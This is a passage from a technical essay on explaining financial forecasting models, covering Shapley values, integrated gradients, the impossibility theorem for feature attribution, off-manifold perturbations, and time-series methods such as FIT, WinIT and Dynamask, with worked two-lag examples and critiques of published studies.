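Applying Shapley values to the decision itself corrects the ranking, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues similarly carried Shapley values through a trading rule to a portfolio's performance. An attribution can take account of a threshold if the owner applies it to the right output, but the resulting values still don't show how the inputs combine. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a system whose score is A₁A₂ has the same decision values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Removing either A₁ or A₂ reverses that system's decision, while the first system's decision changes only if both are removed.

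They recommend reporting the smallest sets of inputs whose removal changes the decision. In the two-input model with a threshold of 1, setting sentiment to zero leaves the forecast at 1 and the trade goes ahead, but setting momentum to zero cancels the trade. By this test, the system bought because of momentum, although sentiment has the steeper slope. For an automatic trading rule, this explanation is probably more useful than any way of dividing the forecast among the inputs.

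How closely forecast error is related to profit depends on the market and the trading rule. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) explains that the two can diverge because error measures ignore how a forecast becomes a decision and the costs of carrying it out. Evidence from electricity trading is mixed. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation in one market between gains in accuracy and gains in profit per trade, and several cases in which a much lower RMSE went with lower total profits. But in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of battery storage, larger forecast errors went with lower daily profits. The owner of a trading system therefore has to measure the relationship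 for that system.

### Weaknesses of the trading test

Deza and colleagues changed only the tweets and kept the actual share prices, so their description of the altered inputs as adverse market conditions is too generous. If public opinion of Charter really had turned, its share price would probably have moved too. The test is a good simulation of a faulty data feed, or of someone posting fake tweets to mislead the system, but not of a market crisis. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of robustness tests in general, arguing that corrupting a model's inputs doesn't reveal the failures that would appear if the process generating the data changed.

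The range check is also weak because it tests each feature separately. The 13 features include both the number and the percentage of positive tweets, and the algorithm can raise one without the other, producing combinations that no collection of tweets could have. Such combinations may cause some of the damage to returns.

The trading system performed much better in the training period than in the test period. The loose rule returned 12,382.9 percent on Charter in training and 12.2 percent in the test. During the test period, the loose rule beat holding the share for four of the eight shares, and the strict rule did so for two. A large difference between training and test results suggests overfitting, and an overfitted model may react to small changes in its inputs in ways that a better one would not. The forecasts from altered inputs still describe this model correctly, but they are weak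 evidence about trading systems in general.

The test was also short, at 95 days. Charter's price typically moved by about 1.6 percent between open and close, so the average return on 33 trades has a standard error of nearly 0.3 percentage points. The extra trades returned about zero on average, compared with 0.32 percent for the original ones, and chance could easily explain that difference. The strict rule made as few as seven trades, so one unusual day can determine its result.

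Deza and colleagues didn't compare altered inputs with an attribution method such as integrated gradients or SHAP, so we can't tell from the study whether altered inputs led to better decisions than a ranking would have. They also didn't try random changes of the same size. Random changes to the tweets might also have lowered returns in most cases, so it isn't clear how much the slopes contributed.

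### Rating models by altering prices

Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method*, tested share-price forecasts with fixed alterations that don't require gradients. They gave each model 80 days of prices and asked for the next 20. In each 80-day window, they altered one price by setting it to zero, halving it or deleting it. A zero resembles a data-entry error, and a halved price might follow from a share split. They measured how much the model's largest error changed.

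The models included ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors; Chronos, a network already trained on many time series; and general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi-3. Chronos had the smallest forecast errors, but Gemini, given a chart of the prices as well as the numbers, was the most robust. The alterations changed its largest error by 6.49 on average, compared with 28.53 for Phi-3 with numbers alone.

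Setting a price to zero did the most harm, but altering inputs did not always worsen the results, just as in the trading system. On average, the models predicted the direction of prices least accurately with unaltered data, when they were right 49.97 percent of the time. Guessing would do about as well, so the small improvements after an alteration probably mean nothing.

In a survey of 26 people, the rankings made it somewhat easier to compare the models' robustness. Participants' own rankings matched the published ones closely when prices were set to zero (correlation 0.91) but hardly at all when prices were halved (0.14). Fixed alterations are easier to explain to a board than a gradient-based search, but they involve no search for the alterations to which the model is most vulnerable.

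### Attributions and ratings side by side

*On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2025) combines attributions with ratings. It compares ARIMA, gradient-boosted trees (also used by Gu and colleagues), Chronos, and the language model Llama, with and without extra training on the task. The data were daily prices of six shares over 250 days, electricity use in a building, pedestrian counts in Melbourne, and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts.

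Widener and colleagues calculated two more ratings by comparing the models' errors across groups, this time without altering any prices. One estimates how much the error depends on which company's shares the model is forecasting, after adjusting for the month. The other is based on statistical tests for differences in errors between months, and adds up the significant results, with more weight for stronger evidence. They call these rating-driven explanations. The table gives the results for share prices, where lower is better in every column. The scaled error expresses the forecast error as a multiple of the share's average price change over five days in the training data.

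| Model | Scaled error | Percentage error | Company rating | Month rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 5.48 | 5.30 | 13.64 | 0.66 |
| ARIMA | 7.69 | 5.90 | 18.19 | 0.75 |
| Llama, extra training | 8.92 | 8.64 | 20.20 | 0.85 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.32 | 10.27 | 28.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama | 88.06 | 169.03 | 106.02 | 0.27 |

The attributions came from SHAP and LIME. For the gradient boosting model, four of the five most important features were lagged prices and the other was a five-day moving average. Calendar features had almost no importance. For Chronos, four of the top five were also lagged prices and the other was the average of all past prices.

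In the SHAP attributions, gradient boosting and Chronos look similar because both appear to follow recent prices. Yet Chronos has the best company rating of the five models, while gradient boosting has the second worst. The two lists of features would have given an owner no reason to expect this difference.

Gradient boosting hardly used the calendar, yet its errors varied with the month as much as those of any other model. These results are compatible, since ignoring the month could be why its errors differ between months. The ratings also depend on what happened in the market, which an attribution of the forecast leaves out.

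Widener and colleagues suggest that relying on features that vary with the calendar makes the month rating worse, and that fitting patterns specific to one series makes the company rating worse. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have removed the suspected features, retrained the model and checked whether the rating improved.

The company rating may also add little to an ordinary measure of accuracy. It ranks the five models in the same order as their percentage errors do, and the corresponding rating for pedestrian counts does the same for the four models it covers. One reason for the match is that the errors are apparently in the original units. A model that is always 5 percent out misses a $500 share price by $25 and a $25 share price by $1.25, so it seems to treat the companies differently even though its percentage error is the same for both.

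The month rating has the opposite fault, because it rewards a bad model. Llama without extra training had by far the largest errors but the best month rating, probably because its errors were so large and erratic that the tests could not detect differences between months. The test data also cover only the last 50 trading days before March 22, 2024, which fall in parts of January, February and March. Each month appears only once, so a seasonal weakness looks the same as one difficult month.

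The attributions for Chronos also need caution because Widener and colleagues computed SHAP on a gradient-boosting model trained to imitate Chronos, not on Chronos itself. On share prices, the two models had similar scaled errors (5.48 and 5.60). On pedestrian counts, the imitation's error was less than half that of Chronos (0.71 compared with 1.47), so it can't have been reproducing Chronos's forecasts. Even similar errors don't guarantee that two models use their inputs in similar ways, as Gu and colleagues' random forest and one-layer network showed.

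LIME did run on the original models. It divided each price history into segments, replaced some of them and recorded the effect on the last forecast value. For ARIMA, the latest segment mattered most, and for two of the six shares almost no other segment mattered. For Chronos, importance was spread more evenly. However, Widener and colleagues replaced segments with local averages for ARIMA and with zeros for Chronos. Setting a share price to zero changes the input much more than setting it to an average, so the replacements may partly explain the difference between the two models' results.

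The results for Chronos also changed noticeably with 10 segments instead of 20. For car parts, where about three quarters of the monthly sales figures were already zero, replacing segments with zeros made most segments look unimportant. Widener and colleagues advise treating these LIME charts as exploratory, which seems right. An owner who wants to know whether Chronos depends on prices from two months ago could replace those prices with several plausible alternatives and report the range of forecasts.

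## Whether an attribution predicts the effect of changing an input

Deza and colleagues ran their trading system on altered tweets to find out how it would respond. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that one can't, in general, predict the effect of such a change from SHAP values alone.

A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty, although it is only an illustration and not the theorem itself. Let u be momentum, with a baseline of 0, and take two models:

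f(u) = u

g(u) = 3u − 2u²

Both forecasts are 0 at the baseline and 1 at u = 1. Momentum is the only input, so a complete attribution must assign it the whole difference, a score of 1 in both models. If momentum then rises to 1.1, the first forecast rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88. An owner who reads "momentum contributed +1" as "more momentum would raise the forecast" is wrong about the second model. Its forecast peaks at u = 0.75 and is already falling at u = 1, but the score is positive because it measures the net change from u = 0 to u = 1.

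Attributions for the two-input model from the first section can mislead in the same way. With momentum m = 2 and slightly bad news, s = −0.25, the forecast is 0.5, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values from a zero baseline assign momentum a score of +0.75. But raising momentum to 2.2 lowers the forecast to 0.45, because momentum amplifies the bad news. At m = 4 and s = −0.5, momentum's score is zero, but raising it to 5 lowers the forecast from −1 to −1.5.

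### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. If a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, these methods score an input as its function's value today minus that function's value at the baseline (or its average over a background sample). Gradient saliency isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

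The owner wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near today's input, for example that a small rise in momentum raises the forecast, or that it lowers it. The owner has some rule for turning the scores into an answer. It can be any rule, including one that involves chance. Its sensitivity (a term from statistics, unrelated to sensitivity analysis) is the probability that it answers "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true. Both probabilities are for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

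specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing "raises" at random with probability p gives sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, so no rule can beat random guessing by this standard. The obvious rule, that a positive score means "raises", does worse than a fair coin, which scores one half on both measures. The rule has zero specificity for the model g, and zero sensitivity for a model that rises near today's input after a long fall from the baseline.

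The argument also requires that, whichever way the forecast moves near the input, the class of models includes some that compensate further away, so that the scores stay the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear regressions don't, because their slopes are the same everywhere. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, because the compensation has to happen there.

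The proof constructs two models with identical scores and opposite behaviour. With one input at u = 1 and a neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1, the steps are:

1. Pick a score for momentum, say 1.
2. Inside the neighbourhood, give one model a rising line and the other a falling line, both passing through a forecast of 1 at u = 1.
3. Outside it, join each line to a forecast of 0 at the baseline. The rising line can run straight to 0. The falling model climbs from 0 at u = 0 to 1.1 at u = 0.9, and then turns down.
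4. If there are other inputs, add the same functions of those inputs to both models, which gives them the same scores in both.

A rule that uses only the scores returns "raises" with the same probability, q, for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q. The construction works for any score in step 1, so these limits still apply if the owner trusts only large scores.

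*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar title but a different result, which concerns how retraining a model changes the rankings of overlapping features.

### How often the scores mislead in practice

The theorem is about the worst case over all models, so it would hold even if SHAP correctly predicted the direction of an input's effect for 99 percent of the models that firms use. Its practical importance depends on how common the bad cases are.

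Bad cases can occur even in simple models. For au + bu², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the score at u = 1 is a + b and the slope is a + 2b. These have opposite signs about one time in ten. At that rate, a daily report on hundreds of shares would contain many errors.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions for trained neural networks could show which way to move an input to get a better outcome, or whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. They plotted how often the answers were right at different thresholds for turning an attribution score into an answer. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often lay close to the diagonal that guessing would produce. This suggests that the problem described by the theorem also occurs in trained networks. However, they report only the curves, not the areas beneath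 them, so the average advantage over guessing is hard to quantify.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain slopes can do better on questions about very small changes to an input. In the one-input example, the two models have slopes of 1 and −1 at u = 1, so the slope distinguishes them. The slope is less useful for larger changes, as in the example of the capped momentum term.

A recent test on a language model had less discouraging results for signs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for features inside the model with the measured effects of deleting them. The rankings by SHAP score did not match the measured effects, but the signs of the scores were more reliable. The test covered only one model and one task, and deleting a feature is a much larger change than adjusting it slightly.

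*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME can fail to detect locally important features even when they are calculated exactly and the features are independent.

### Whether real models are smooth enough

One reply to the theorem is that its awkward models may be rougher than any that a firm would use. For a smooth model with one input, the amount of smoothness needed is easy to calculate. If the baseline is a distance d below the actual input, then

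slope × d = score + ½ × curvature × d²

where the slope is the one at the actual input and the curvature is the second derivative at some point between the two. For g, d is 1 and the curvature is −4 throughout, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The score is sure to have the right sign if the curvature stays below 2 × |score| / d² in size. A score of 1 at a distance of 1 allows a curvature of up to 2, but a score of 0.1 allows only 0.2. Large scores are therefore safer than small ones, provided the owner can vouch for a limit on the curvature.

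Limiting only the model's steepness helps much less. The falling model in the proof is never steeper than about 1.22, so a limit of 1.25 would allow both it and its rising counterpart. Bilodeau and colleagues also say that such a limit isn't enough by itself to avoid the theorem, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of regression models with limited steepness that still have misleading SHAP scores.

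*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that attributions' failure on highly non-linear models is unsurprising, and proves a failure for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. The objection understates the theorem, since the falling model has only one bend.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation provides any information about a model beyond its forecast. They take all the models in a class that make the same forecast for today's input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well the models in each set can fit random labels.

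By this test, slopes are uninformative if the owner knows only that the model is differentiable. This is true even if the model stays within a tiny distance of a straight line, because a small, fast ripple can have any slope at a given point. Slopes become informative if both their size and the rate at which they change are limited. SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise.

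This result extends the problem beyond complete methods and also identifies models for which explanations are "informative", which only means that they reveal something about the model. A sum of 500 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 1,500. That depth still counts as limited, but the result gives no reason to expect SHAP to reveal much about such a model. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much an explanation reveals.

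Their most practical suggestion is to report how stable the explanation is around today's input. For g, the owner could report that the slope is −1 at u = 1 and stays between −0.6 and −1.4 for any u from 0.9 to 1.1. This range guarantees that g falls if momentum rises by up to 0.1. But such a range can be hard to establish for a large network, and checking a few nearby points doesn't prove it.

### Credit and prediction

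Another reply is that attributions were never meant to predict anything. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe them as distributing credit for a forecast, and distinguish this from asking how the forecast would change if someone intervened on an input. On this view, momentum's score of 1 in model g is correct because momentum accounted for the whole rise from the baseline.

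This is a good defence of the scores, but it does not help an owner who planned to use them for prediction. The theorem concerns what users can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP scores. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity without contradiction, so Sarpong and Commey are inaccurate when they also describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

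Günther and colleagues argue that a good local explanation should reveal something about how the model behaves at inputs other than the one being explained, because the algorithms all examine the model at such inputs. This is reasonable for a method advertised as giving insight into a model. It is less persuasive when a fund only wants to divide yesterday's forecast among its data suppliers, because a fair and consistent division may be enough for that purpose.

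*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes attributing the change in forecast between two specified sets of inputs, rather than the gap from a background sample, so that the scores add up to the effect of the change. Suppose momentum in the two-input model rises from 2 to 2.2 while sentiment falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The forecast falls from 2 to 1.88. Shapley values with today's input as the baseline give momentum +0.09 and sentiment −0.21, which add up to the actual change of −0.12. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the baseline is now inside the neighbourhood of interest. But the owner has to run the model on the new inputs to calculate the scores, and that run already gives the total change, which the attribution only divides between the inputs.

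The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that drop completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions up from very simple models. Dropping completeness doesn't by itself make the scores predictive, since a method that gave every input a score of zero would also be linear and incomplete.

### Querying the model directly

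Bilodeau and colleagues advise owners to define the task first and then run the model on the inputs that the task involves. For "what happens if momentum rises to 1.1?", one extra forecast gives the answer directly. The altered tweets in the trading system were tests of this kind. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, follow the same advice differently, by training an attribution method for language models to minimise a loss that the user chooses. They note that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, which learns an order of importance instead of a complete set of scores.

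Testing features in combination takes more forecasts than testing them one at a time. Setting every subset of ten features to baseline values takes 1,024 forecasts, or about a second if each forecast takes a millisecond, and the number doubles with each extra feature. For the models of Gu and colleagues, which had 920 inputs, changing each input separately takes 920 forecasts per share, and changing every pair takes 422,740. Trying every subset is impossible. Arora and colleagues make the same point about the components inside a language model, where testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ runs.

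This limit gives little reason to prefer SHAP, because SHAP's exact formula also covers every subset of inputs. It is a stronger reason to use slopes, which a neural network's software can calculate for all the inputs at once.

The number of queries needed also depends on whether the owner wants an average or a guarantee. If the owner wants to know how often the forecast turns negative when all the inputs vary at random within stated ranges, 10,000 draws give an estimate with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however many inputs there are. Finding a rare failure is much harder. If the model fails only when ten independent inputs are all in the upper half of their ranges, about one draw in a thousand will reveal the failure, and 3,000 draws will miss it about 5 percent of the time. With twenty such inputs, the failure appears in about one draw in a million. A search that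 uses slopes to choose the next query, as Deza and colleagues did, may find it sooner, but it can also stall where the slopes are close to zero.

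## A two-lag model: inputs that never occur together

An owner who queries a model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, gets its exact forecast for any input, even one that could never occur. Suppose a model uses a one-year and a two-year interest rate, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the two have a correlation of 0.99. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.99)), or about 0.14 points. If the owner raises the one-year rate by 1 point and leaves the two-year rate alone, the gap moves by about seven standard deviations. Each rate may still be within its historical range, so checking each range separately would miss the problem. The pair is an off-manifold input, unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

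Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how extrapolation distorts permutation importance. They trained random forests on 200 observations of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, where the outcome depended on only one of them. The forests' forecasts barely depended on the irrelevant input where there were data. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree forecasts an average of outcomes from whichever populated corner its splits lead to, so the forecasts there depended on both inputs. Shuffling moves many observations into those corners, which makes the irrelevant input look important. Neural networks had a different fault, as their forecasts in the corners varied widely from one trained network to the next.

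In a larger simulation with ten inputs, two of them correlated, the correlated pair ranked above three inputs with the same true effect in forests and networks, and often above one whose effect was 20 percent larger. The order stayed correct in linear regressions because their slopes are the same everywhere. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP, whose interventional version mixes inputs in the same way. A model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so tests that use only artificial inputs can mislead.

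### Scores for the older lag

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reduces the problem to a single series with two lags. With x₁ as the older lag and x₂ as the latest, its three models are

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

In the data for f₁ and f₂, the latest lag is δ times the older one plus random noise. The data for f₃ has no noise, so the latest lag is exactly δx₁, the bracket is always zero, and f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁. By the paper's criteria, the older lag should score zero in f₁ and f₃, and above zero in f₂.

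| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP is a widely used program for estimating the SHAP values of any model. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to sequences by replacing whole features, whole events or single values with training-set averages. To save time, it treats all the old events as one. TS-MULE (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) is a form of LIME developed for forecasting models. It replaces randomly chosen segments of a series with uninformative values such as zeros. ShapTime divides the history into a few periods and computes a Shapley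 value for each from the model's average forecasts.

Most of these scores are the older lag's coefficient, which is γ in f₂ and −γδ in f₃. The saliency scores therefore imply that γ and δ are both 0.5 in size. Integrated gradients multiplies the coefficient by the input's distance from the baseline. If the older lag follows a standard normal distribution, its average distance from zero is 0.80, which gives the reported scores of 0.40 for f₂ and 0.20 for f₃. KernelSHAP gives nearly the same scores, as expected for a linear model. Both families of method therefore detect the older lag in f₃ and give similar estimates of its effect.

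### Whether the general claims follow

One small model is enough to prove that SHAP sometimes fails a criterion. But the two-lag paper also concludes that standard methods fail "by construction", and its results for f₁ do not support that. Saliency, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP all correctly give the older lag zero in f₁ and a positive score in f₂.

For a model like f₁, conditional SHAP credits the older lag because that lag helps to predict the latest one. Interventional SHAP gives the older lag zero, as KernelSHAP's score confirms. The paper's proof that SHAP fails uses such a model, but its argument that both versions credit the older lag is wrong about the interventional one.

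A more general proof in an appendix uses a measure of how much the average forecast changes when only the older lag is known. This measure is proportional to |βδ| for f₁ and to |βδ + γ| for f₂. The two are equal when γ = −2βδ, so the measure can't distinguish a model that ignores the older lag from one that uses it. This result is correct, but the paper then applies it to SHAP and LIME on the grounds that their scores are at least some positive multiple of the measure. KernelSHAP contradicts that claim because its score on f₁ is zero, while the measure is positive.

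TS-MULE's failure on f₁ rests on a score of 0.01. The method fits its linear model to random samples, so an error of that size would be unsurprising, and the paper gives no margin of error. Dynamask passes on f₂ with the same score of 0.01, where it counts as detecting a real effect. A threshold of 0.05 would reverse both results. The paper allows thresholds above zero, and a threshold of 1.5 would let ShapTime separate f₁ from f₂, though not f₃ from f₂. ShapTime's score of 1.27 for an input that f₁ ignores is still a clear failure.

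FIT and WinIT give the older lag a score of zero in all three models. The paper describes these methods and Dynamask as the most promising starting points because they avoid false positives. But a method that always returned zero would do equally well on f₁ and f₃, and only f₂ tests whether a method can detect a real effect.

Every standard method fails on f₃, so the verdict on it needs the closest look. One of the paper's criteria requires that two models with identical forecasts on the data receive identical scores. When x₂ = δx₁, a model that uses only the older lag, βδx₁, makes the same forecasts as f₁. If the older lag must score zero in f₁, it must then also score zero in this model, where it is the only input.

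The paper's definition of dependence has the same difficulty. It says a forecast depends on an input only if that input still affects the forecast once all the other inputs are known. When the lags are exactly tied, knowing either one reveals the other, so neither meets the definition, although the forecast does depend on them. The paper still treats the latest lag as a genuine input to f₁ and f₃, but it does so by reading the formula of f₁, which the criterion of identical scores is supposed to rule out.

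### What happens when the relation breaks

The scores for f₃ can also be useful. Let β = 0.5, γ = 2 and δ = 1, so that

f₃ = 0.5x₂ + 2(x₂ − x₁) = 2.5x₂ − 2x₁

With both lags at 1, f₁ and f₃ both forecast 0.5. If only the older lag falls to 0.8, f₁ still forecasts 0.5, but f₃ forecasts 0.9, exactly as a slope of −2 for the older lag predicts. The score that the paper calls spurious therefore shows how f₃ will behave if the relation between the lags ever fails.

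While a currency peg holds, the exchange rate is the same every day, so the two lags are always equal. On the day after the peg breaks, the latest lag might be 1 and the older one 0.8. The two models gave the same forecasts on every day of the training data, but their forecasts now differ by 0.4.

An owner can't tell from the fit which of these models training will produce, because the bracket is zero throughout the data and every value of γ gives the same errors. Least squares therefore doesn't favor γ = 0. A regression that shrinks its coefficients would divide the weight evenly, giving 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂, which is neither f₁ nor the version with γ = 2.

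The paper also proposes a test for real data that contradicts its conclusion about f₃. If an explanation marks an input as having no direct effect, then changing that input while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. For f₃, changing the older lag from 1 to 0.8 moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, so an explanation that gave the lag zero would fail the test.

The warning matters when a market relation ties the inputs together, such as a currency peg or the usual gap between two interest rates, because that relation can break. If the tie is arithmetic, as when a model's inputs include two rates and the spread between them, no market event can move the spread by itself. Sensitivity to such a change then matters only if the data feed can fail, for instance by updating the rates but not the spread.

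### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over f₃ is an instance of an older debate about Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only inputs that the model uses, while conditional values share credit among inputs that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

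The table shows the results of applying both methods to four models that make identical forecasts whenever the two lags are equal. Each lag is 1 today and averages zero in the data.

| Model | Interventional: older, latest | Conditional: older, latest | Forecast if the older lag alone falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₂ (f₁) | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2.5x₂ − 2x₁ (f₃) | −2, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.9 |
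| 0.5x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.45 |

The conditional values are the same for all four models, so the owner can't use them to spot the problem with f₃, but the interventional values can reveal it. The combination of −2 and 2.5 for two closely tied inputs is a warning sign, because the model's forecast depends heavily on a difference between them that has always been zero.

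According to Chen and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues endorse the interventional version and object that the conditional version gives importance to features the model never uses. Critics of the interventional version reply that it evaluates the model on impossible data. Both objections are correct, but neither settles the matter, because the four models in the table differ only in their forecasts for inputs that have not occurred.

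Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a logistic regression an interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The experiment still fairly illustrates how the values can be useful, since a refused applicant wants to know which changes would alter the model's decision.

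For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight among correlated inputs, also improved the interventional values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours.

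For a financial model, the interventional version is usually the better choice, because the owner is responsible for what the model does. An owner who instead wants to learn which data carry information about the market may find it easier to change the model than the explanation. Conditional values also depend on a second statistical model, which estimates how the inputs move together. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the need for this estimate as a disadvantage.

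*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that uses the direction of cause and effect. When one input drives another, interventional values include only the first input's direct effect on the forecast, while causal values also include the effect that passes through the second. The direction is known for two lags, because only the earlier one can affect the later one, but the owner would have to assume it for two interest rates on the same day.

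### Drawing replacements that fit the other inputs

A more cautious perturbation replaces an input only with values that are plausible given the rest. The method of Borgonovo and colleagues does this for permutation. For the one-year interest rate, it works as follows:

1. Convert each rate to a normal score, which gives its rank in the data as a position on a bell curve.
2. Predict the one-year score from the two-year score, and record each day's error.
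3. Shuffle the errors between days and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to interest rates and run the model.

The two-year rate still largely determines the new one-year rate, so the pair stays close to the data. This closeness is guaranteed only if the scores are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). Under that assumption, moves in two inputs become almost unrelated as they get more extreme, whereas many financial series reach their extremes together in a crisis. The method may therefore be least reliable in crises, the periods an owner worries about most.

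FIT, short for feature importance in time, uses a generator, a separate model trained to produce realistic values. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, measure how far the day's new data moved the forecast. They then keep the new value of one feature, draw the other features from the generator given that value and the past, and average the resulting forecasts. The feature's score is the part of the move that it explains. If a forecast rose from 1 to 2 percent, and the new value of momentum alone would have taken it to 1.8, momentum would explain 0.8 of the move. (The actual method compares probability distributions with a measure called KL divergence.)

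FIT scores a value only against the forecast made when that value arrives, so it misses delayed effects. This is probably why it gives the older lag in f₂ a score of zero. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) tested FIT on artificial data where a spike in one feature changes the outcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIT scored 0.803 when the effect was immediate and 0.002 when it was delayed.

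Their own method, WinIT, scored 1.0 and 0.996. It removes a feature from a given day onward, using a generator that uses only earlier values, and then removes it from the following day onward. The difference between the two effects is that day's score. For f₁ with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and both lags at 1, removing both lags changes the average forecast by 0.5, to 0. Removing only the latest lag changes nothing, because the generator predicts it perfectly from the older one, so the older lag scores 0.5 and the latest scores 0.

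That is a reasonable answer if the question is when the information arrived, but it assigns all the importance to a lag that f₁ does not use. The calculation for f₃ is the same. The reported zeros are therefore hard to reconcile with WinIT's formula. FIT and WinIT were designed for models that output class probabilities, so the zeros may come from how the paper adapted the methods to a numerical forecast.

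Both methods assume that the generator has learned how the inputs move together and that they will keep doing so. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that when heart rate and blood pressure change independently, it can be a sign that a patient is unstable. When two interest rates that usually move together diverge, it may likewise be a sign of market trouble, and a generator trained in normal times would hardly ever produce that case.

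### Smoothing inputs instead of removing them

Dynamask avoids the need for a generator. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, give each value in the input a mask m between 0 and 1 and replace the value with

m·x + (1 − m)·μ

where μ is a moving average of the same feature. A mask of 1 keeps the value, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the average. A search then adjusts all the masks to keep the forecast close to the original while retaining only a chosen fraction of the inputs. A further penalty discourages masks that jump from one day to the next. The values that keep a high mask are the explanation. For forecasting, the average can use past values only.

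Dynamask's smoothing assumes that a smoothed history is realistic and that important information appears as a departure from the recent average. If both lags are 1, their average is also 1, so masking changes nothing and can't show how much the model relies on the level. If δ is 0.5 and the lags are 1 and 0.5, replacing the latest with their average gives 0.75, which breaks the relation the method was meant to preserve. Dynamask also smooths each feature separately, so it can smooth one interest rate and leave a related one unchanged.

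*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach to explaining time-series models, and learned masks as more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP. But when *TIMING* (2025) re-evaluated several newer methods in a way that stopped positive and negative scores from cancelling, integrated gradients, an older method, did remarkably well in comparison.

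### Moving related inputs together

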